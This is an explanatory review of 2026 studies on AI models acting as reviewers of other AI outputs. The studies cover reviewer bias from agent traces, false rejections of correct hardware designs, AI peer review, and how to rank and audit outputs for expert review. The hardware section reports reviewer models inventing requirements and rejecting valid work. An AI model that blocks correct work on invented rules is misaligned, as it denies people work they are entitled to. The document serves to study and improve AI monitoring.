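AI agents often return an answer with a trace, a written account of the steps they claim to have taken. A thorough-looking trace might lead a reviewing model to accept bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The reviewing model saw the request, several candidate restaurants, excerpts from real customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation.

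The researchers built each task so that they knew the right verdict. The recommended restaurant either met every criterion or failed exactly one, and an excerpt always revealed the failure. The trace ranged from none to a long account with a claim that the failed criterion had been double-checked. Five models gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

Longer traces did not make the models more gullible. When the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace cut misses from 1.4% of flawed recommendations to 0%. But false alarms rose from 39% of correct recommendations to 60%. Chen and colleagues work out the cost for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed:

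| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations missed | 500 × 1.4% = 7 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 500 × 39% = 195 | 500 × 60% = 300 |
| Cost if a miss and a false alarm each cost 1 unit | 202 | 300 |
| Cost if a miss costs 15 units | 300 | 300 |

The trace prevents seven misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than 105 / 7 = 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. A hospital might well consider a missed emergency that much worse. However, the figure of 15 depends on very few errors. Each percentage comes from about 285 verdicts (19 tasks, five models, three runs), so 1.4% is only four misses. With three misses, the break-even point would have been 20.

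The models also differed widely. The false-alarm rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% without a trace to 96% with the longest trace, which makes the model almost useless as a filter. The rates for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

Much of the problem came from how the researchers displayed the evidence. In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated this reason and, with the longest trace, cut Qwen3-Next's false alarms from 96% to 65%.

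Even with the names, false alarms rose as the trace grew. For Google's Gemma 3, they rose from 5% without a trace to 30% with the longest. Many of the remaining false alarms occurred because the model marked an answer wrong when no customer review confirmed one of the criteria. An organisation can reduce both problems by naming the subject of every piece of evidence and removing or shortening the trace before the reviewing model reads the answer.

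Filtering by the model's stated confidence would have helped with only some models. Gemma 3's stated confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. Qwen3-Next's averaged 94 out of 100 when it was wrong and 95 when it was right.

### Reviewers from the same or a different family

A model from another company seems a better reviewer than the model that wrote the work, which may overlook its own errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the work in 900 sessions. A program counted a planted error as found if a reviewer's comment matched its location or wording closely enough.

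GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3%, a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new session, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither was a good reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 38% of the planted errors, and only 29% of its comments matched one. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so using a model from a different family is not an advantage in itself.

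One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude. But in a comparison on 145 errors, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English and the program compared them with Korean descriptions.

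Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found to only 58.0%. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation gave an F1 score of 21.7%, which was worse than a single fresh review.

The GPT and Gemini reviewers produced 1,995 false positives. Song attributes 187 of them (9.4%) to the reviewer's own knowledge, and 136 of those were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. The counts are approximate because Song sorted the comments by keyword and did not check them by hand. A reviewer can wrongly claim that a feature does not exist when its training data are older than the feature. Software could dismiss many of these claims by looking up the feature in current documentation.

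Reviewers also labelled each problem as critical, major or minor, which suggests an obvious reading order for a busy expert. The GPT and Gemini reviewers gave one of the two higher labels to 70.0% of their true findings, but also to 54.7% of their false ones. Applied to Song's totals, those shares give:

| Severity label | Matched a planted error | Did not match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or major | 540 | 1,087 | 33% |
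| Minor | 231 | 901 | 20% |
| All findings | 771 | 1,988 | 28% |

If an expert read only the critical and major findings, two in three of them would still match no planted error, and the expert would miss 231 of the 771 true findings. True precision may be somewhat higher, because Song counted comments on real defects that nobody had planted as false.

### Models that reject correct hardware designs

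*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used simulation, a firmer way to establish which answers were correct. The test used 114 pairs of circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Both designs in a pair had the same specification, but one passed its simulation tests and the other failed. Of the faulty designs, 97 were real failures by code-writing models, and engineers had put faults into the other 17. Twelve models judged each design separately, without running it.

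Together, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. The table shows four of the models. Its last column applies their error rates to a more realistic workload in which only 1% of designs are faulty.

| Model | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected | Precision in the test (half faulty) | Precision if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 36% |
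| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 95% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 63% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons before verdict | 8.8% | 19.3% | 83% | 5% |

In a batch of 10,000 designs, 100 of them faulty, Claude Haiku 5.5 would send engineers about 270 flags and GPT-4.1 about 5,900. Both would catch nearly all the faults, so a team that compared only the share of faults caught would see little difference between the models.

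The false rejections commonly occurred because models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that the specification did not contain, or objected to legal syntax. Some "correct" designs were also doubtful. All 12 models rejected one that had passed its tests, and Mahmud found that it conflicted with its specification.

The most effective remedy was to ask for reasons before the verdict. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted it. A model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change it. When Mahmud reversed the order and told the models to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. In three models that benefited, the new order alone raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. The tracing instruction lowered it by 1 point if the verdict still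 came first, but both changes together raised it by 13 points.

The new prompt improved GPT-4.1's accuracy, cutting its false rejections from 67 to 22, but its misses rose from 2 to 10. In this test, the new prompt is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 5.6 times as bad as a false rejection (45 / 8). If 1% of designs were faulty, that limit would rise to about 560 times. The new prompt reduced Gemma 4's false rejections without increasing its misses, so a team needs to measure both kinds of error for its own model.

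Asking the same model five times and taking the majority did not help, because the model gave the same verdict all five times on at least 93% of designs. Comparing different models was more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 designs and were right about 217 of them, so a team could simulate only the nine they disagreed on. Mahmud picked this pair after seeing the results, so the pair may do less well on new designs.

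A model can also be right to flag an answer but give the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but cited valid syntax as the error. An engineer who checked only that complaint would find it mistaken and might approve the design. In an audit by other models, 94% of the correct rejections named the real defect. For Llama 3.3, an older Meta model, only 56% did.

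### False flags on scientific papers

The share of flags that are false also depends on the kind of error flagged. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI systems that review scientific papers, including their own, Skepthical. They inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. A panel of three models decided whether each review had found the errors. The systems also reviewed clean copies, which the researchers used to count false positives.

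Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5, given long instructions, found 61% and 81%. On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. That figure is a share of flags, so it isn't comparable with the shares of correct work that models rejected in the restaurant and hardware tests.

Mathematics flags were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. If an expert needs ten minutes to check any flag, finding each correct mathematics flag takes about 14 minutes in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, compared with just over ten for a general flag.

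These percentages are less certain than they look. The judges agreed closely on whether a review had found an inserted error, but much less on whether a general flag on a clean paper was false. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified which mathematics flags were false, so its mistakes affect the 30% and 67% figures and may favour Skepthical. A general flag can also be true but trivial, since the category includes typing errors.

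The instructions affected false flags as much as the choice of model did. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7 on the astrophysics papers:

| Instructions | Errors found | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a referee's report | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| 471 words naming the kinds of error to look for | 52.5% | 19.3% |
| 5,946 words that also explain how to check for them | 53.3% | 5.2% |

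The model found more errors when the instructions named the kinds to look for, but it also raised many more false flags, most of them about mathematics. With the detailed instructions, it still found more errors and avoided most of the false flags. The detailed instructions did not lower the share of false flags on the machine-learning papers, which was about 11% with either set of instructions.

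Tools helped when the system used them. With the long instructions, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote short programs to check calculations and found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but never did. Skepthical always tries to retrieve them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it had no such lead, perhaps because the other models' training had already covered the literature.

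### Which flags deserve an expert's time

Flags that point to a contradiction between two passages are a good use of an expert's time. General flags were rarely false, and the expert can check a contradiction by reading both passages. Deciding which passage is right often takes expertise. Many other flags need an automatic check first:

| The flag says that... | Check before sending it to an expert |
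|---|---|
| a calculation or equation is wrong | Run it in code or algebra software, and send it on if it fails or the software can't test it |
| a tool, feature or rule does not exist | Look it up in current documentation |
| a claim has no support | Retrieve the source, and send the flag on if the source is missing or contradicts the claim |
| the output is wrong, but another model accepts it | Run a test if there is one, otherwise send it on |

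No one has tested these steps together. An organisation should also compare severity labels or confidence scores with its own experts' labels before using them to order the queue.

Flags with low precision can still be worth reviewing. If 2% of a certain kind of flag are correct, an expert reads about 50 to find one error, which is worthwhile if the error would do enough harm to justify the time. That is easily true of a possible missed heart attack, but not of a clumsy sentence in a help page. The case for reviewing such flags is weaker if experts develop alert fatigue.

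### Limits of the four experiments

All four experiments used far more errors than most deployed systems produce. Half of the restaurant recommendations and hardware designs were wrong, and the other two experiments put four or five errors into each document. The high error rate most affects the calculation of when a detailed trace is worthwhile. If 1% of the recommendations were flawed instead of half, a detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 15 times.

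Many of the errors were also artificial, so the reviewers are probably worse than these results suggest. Mahmud compared real and artificial faults in the same 42 designs, and the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. In the restaurant test, the evidence of each error was always on the screen, so the 0% miss rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors it has to search for.

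People checked very little of the grading. Two annotators read 103 of the restaurant reviewers' reasons, and a person checked 50 explanations in the hardware test. One of the scientific-paper researchers checked the panel's decisions for a single paper, and only on whether reviews had found the inserted errors. Song did not check the matching program by hand.

None of the experiments gave the flags to experts, so they can't show how much time a second model saves or how many errors the experts would correct. An organisation could measure both by running the second model in shadow mode for a month. Experts would review flagged outputs mixed with randomly chosen unflagged ones, without knowing which were which, and record the time each took. They would then review a second batch with the flags visible, which would show whether the flags helped them find errors or led them to reject good outputs.

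## Experiments on which outputs deserve an expert's time

Even an accurate second model can flag more outputs than experts have time to read, so an organisation still has to choose among them. Suppose a charity's AI assistant writes 1,000 answers a day and its advisers can check 200, a review budget of 20%. The advisers could use any of these rules to pick the 200:

| Rule | Good for | Main weakness |
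|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Estimating the overall error rate and finding unexpected kinds of error | A fifth of the answers contains only about a fifth of the errors |
| Lowest model confidence | Cheap sorting, where confidence tracks accuracy | Misses confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Finding errors that only one model makes | Misses errors that the models share |
| Highest risk of error | Finding as many errors as possible | Can fill the queue with errors that are trivial or that nobody can fix |
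| Highest expected benefit | Preventing the most harm in the time available | Needs estimates of harm, fixability and review time |

A risk score often comes from a reviewing model, so it inherits that model's false alarms.

### Confidence and agreement

A model's stated confidence was a poor guide in the Mount Sinai test. Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, using small Qwen models from Alibaba to generate 20 answers to each question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the answers that came up most often were more likely to be right. On medical questions, accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement unless all 20 answers matched. Even then, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one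 68%.

Agreement between different models can help, but how much depends on what they agree about. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had models sort 300 messages from a public medical website into four levels of urgency. They then simulated a rule that accepts a label when two models agree and sends the message to a person when they don't. The five pairs of models disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages. For the rest, accuracy depended heavily on the label:

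| Label that both models gave | Share correct, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Schedule a visit | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 45–56% |

Most of the wrong "24–48 hours" labels overstated the urgency. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 agreed on this label for 66 messages and were wrong about 49. GPT-4o-mini missed only ten emergencies in the whole set, so at least 39 of the 49 patients needed less urgent care. But up to ten may have had an emergency, and a clinic that trusted the label could have left them waiting a day or two.

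A cautious clinic could accept a self-care label only when both models in a pair assign it. Depending on the pair, that would cover 47 to 75 of the 300 messages, with one to seven mistakes, and leave clinicians at least three quarters of the messages to read. The saving might be larger in an ordinary inbox, because Zhou and Li deliberately included more messages with signs of an emergency than a random sample would contain. Their reference labels are also uncertain, because two researchers set them by revising a model's suggestions and no clinician adjudicated them.

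### Risk and expected benefit

Finding an error is useful only if the reviewer can do something about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore rank outputs by the expected benefit of reviewing them:

expected benefit per minute = chance of error × chance the reviewer can fix it × harm / review time in minutes

These three invented hospital outputs show how this differs from ranking by risk:

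| Output | Chance of error | Fixable | Harm | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of contradictory old records | 80% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Dose in a discharge letter | 30% | 100% | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Opening hours in a reply to a patient | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ranking the outputs by risk puts the summary first, the opening hours second and the dose last, and ranking them by benefit reverses that order. A doctor with ten minutes who starts with the riskiest output spends all ten on the summary and prevents 0.8 units of harm on average. Checking the dose and the opening hours instead would take three minutes and prevent 3.5 units.

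Park and colleagues compared the rankings on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. With a 20% budget, a reviewer could read 144 answers, so even a perfect queue would leave 216 of the 360 wrong ones (60%) unread. Multiplying the average rates by 360 gives the counts in this table:

| Queue | Wrong answers reviewed | Of these, fixable | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left unfixed |
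|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72 | 32 | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Lowest confidence | 75 | 64 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Highest risk | 142 | 43 | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Highest benefit | 144 | 102 | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The risk and benefit queues left nearly the same number of wrong answers unreviewed, and both were close to the best possible result. But the benefit queue contained more than twice as many wrong answers that the reviewer could fix. The confidence queue contained hardly more wrong answers than expected by chance, yet more of them were fixable than in the risk queue.

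These results depend on assumptions about which errors can be fixed, because no expert tried to correct the answers. Park and colleagues gave each type of error a fixability score, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for a claim that overstates its scope. The score combines estimates of whether the evidence shows what to correct and whether there is one clear correction. Separate rules determined which errors counted as fixed, but these also depended largely on the type of error, which favours the benefit queue. When the researchers raised both estimates by 0.2, the benefit queue left slightly more errors unfixed than the risk queue (88.8% against 88.1%). The main test also assumed that every review took the same time.

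The benefit queue also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Weighted by harm, 67% of the wrong answers went unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk queue, because the benefit queue prioritised wrong numbers that were easy to correct from the source. Software could probably correct many of those without an expert.

The benchmark gives no credit for stopping an answer that the reviewer can't repair. A doctor can often stop such an answer, so in a hospital "fixable" should mean the chance that the reviewer prevents the harm. If the doctor in the example could withhold the summary, its fixability would rise from 10% to 100%, and its benefit per minute would rise to 0.8, which would move it from last place to second. With only ten minutes available, the doctor should review it first, because that review alone would prevent 8 units of harm. Sorting by benefit per minute works best when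 the time budget is much larger than the time any single review takes.

### PinSieve: random audits of what nobody reviewed

As with flagged outputs, reviewers need a random sample of what a risk or benefit queue leaves out. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a website where people save and share images, uses such a sample in its system for finding low-quality content.

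Simple models and rules first handle the easy items, and the unresolved "grey zone" items go to a vision-language model. It uses an item's image and text to score how likely the item is to be low quality. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and human reviewers get the rest. In production, the new model passed 42% of grey-zone items, compared with 20% for the previous system. Review productivity rose by 26%, and the estimated share of low-quality items that passed by mistake fell slightly, to about 13%.

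Pinterest can't get that last figure from its ordinary reviews, because nobody reads most of the items that pass. It audits a sample of them and records each item's chance of selection. An audited item then counts for all the similar items that reviewers did not see. Suppose that 4,200 of 10,000 items pass and reviewers audit 5% of those at random:

- Reviewers find 1,300 low-quality items among the 5,800 that the model sent them.
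- They find 10 more among the 210 audited items. Each stands for 1 / 0.05 = 20 items, so about 200 low-quality items passed.
- The estimated miss rate is 200 / (1,300 + 200) ≈ 13%.

Without the weighting, the miss rate would appear to be 10 / 1,310, or less than 1%. The corrected estimate is still rough because there were only ten errors in the audit, and the true rate could be between about 7% and 22%.

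The labels are also used in later training, where the same imbalance can do damage. Gao and colleagues tested monthly retraining on six months of past data, checking each new version on the following month. A program chose batches of 50,000 examples, mixing representative, uncertain and recent items. It accepted a batch only if the share of low-quality items and the spread of scores were close to those in real traffic. If the lower-scoring half of items had passed automatically, the average miss rate would have been 13.3% after retraining on these batches, 17.7% after retraining on random examples and 21.7% without retraining. In a separate test, retraining on the model's own mistakes raised the miss rate to 72%. Most of those mistakes were probably good items that the model had wrongly sent to reviewers, so it may have learned to pass nearly everything. Unlike the production figures above,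 these results come from offline tests.

Pinterest also trains the model on rationales that a "teacher" model writes for each human label. A fluent rationale can still cite something that isn't in the image. In a check of sampled rationales, 92.2% were judged faithful. Of the rest, 44% seemed to come from mistaken human labels and 39% from teacher-model errors, so checking rationales can also reveal reviewers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues give no sample size and did not measure whether removing the bad rationales improved the model.

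An organisation that can review 200 outputs a day could combine these methods by choosing 160 for their expected benefit and 40 at random. Over 20 working days, the random sample would total 800 outputs. If 5% of them were wrong, the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Learning to defer

The ranking rules above ask little about the expert. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to predict both what the right answer is and whether an expert would do better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the basic rule for a task with a fixed set of possible answers:

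send the case to the expert if: chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the model is right

The cases in which the model is least confident are not always the ones where an expert can help most. If the model has a 55% chance of being right about a blurred scan and the radiologist has a 50% chance, sending the scan wastes the radiologist's time. On a clearer scan, the model might have an 85% chance and the radiologist 95%, so the radiologist can help more there.

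Training aims to minimise the model's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases the model passes on. One common method treats "ask the expert" as an extra answer that the model can choose. Training makes the model more likely to choose that answer in cases like those the expert got right.

The idea grew out of 1950s research on classifiers that could decline to answer. Madras and colleagues extended it in 2018 to account for the strengths and biases of the expert who takes over, and Mozannar and Sontag developed the extra-answer method in 2020. In 2024, Alves and colleagues added limits on each expert's workload. But most methods of this kind still learn their rule from a fixed set of past decisions, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026).

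Saketos and colleagues instead have the system learn while it operates and take account of the queue. Their rule compares two costs:

send the answer to an expert if: chance the model is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review + cost of the extra delay

Suppose a wrong answer costs £100, a review costs £20, and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong. The expected cost of accepting the answer is £30, so it should go to an expert when the queue is empty. If the queue is long and adding one more case would delay others at a cost of £15, the review costs £35 in total and the system should accept the answer.

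The system can estimate the model's accuracy only from reviewed answers, because answers accepted without review produce no labels. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple system may stop sending such answers for review, even if many later ones are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which rises only as correct answers accumulate, so the system sends more answers for review when it has little evidence. On the medical questions, in a simulation where the experts were always right, a system that treated the model's confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method.

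### Reviewers who tire

A tired expert may no longer be a better choice than the model. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, it should send the case to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time in the morning, but not to the same radiologist in the evening if her accuracy has fallen to 75%. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

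Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how many cases it sends. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count the cases an expert has handled and set upper and lower limits on the workload. They assume that an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. They tested their method on a set of everyday images and averaged its accuracy over different workloads. When experts tired quickly, it scored 72.4, compared with 67.4 for the best earlier method. When experts stayed accurate, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8.

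Both teams simulated the experts, although they based some of the accuracy curves on real people. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. Real reviewers can take a break or hand over to a colleague, which may be safer than giving the model the cases it handles worst.

None of these experiments measured how real experts' accuracy changes as they work through differently ordered queues. Zhou and Li assumed that reviewers would correct every case they received, and Park and colleagues used rules in place of reviewers. Pinterest used real reviewers, but Gao and colleagues do not report the reviewers' accuracy over a shift.

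An organisation could measure reviewer fatigue by randomly assigning experts each week to a queue ranked by risk or one ranked by expected benefit, planting the same errors in both, and comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift. If the rates fall, experts should see the outputs with the highest expected benefit early in the shift. The organisation should spread the random sample over the whole day, because tired reviewers who miss errors would make the system look more accurate than it is.
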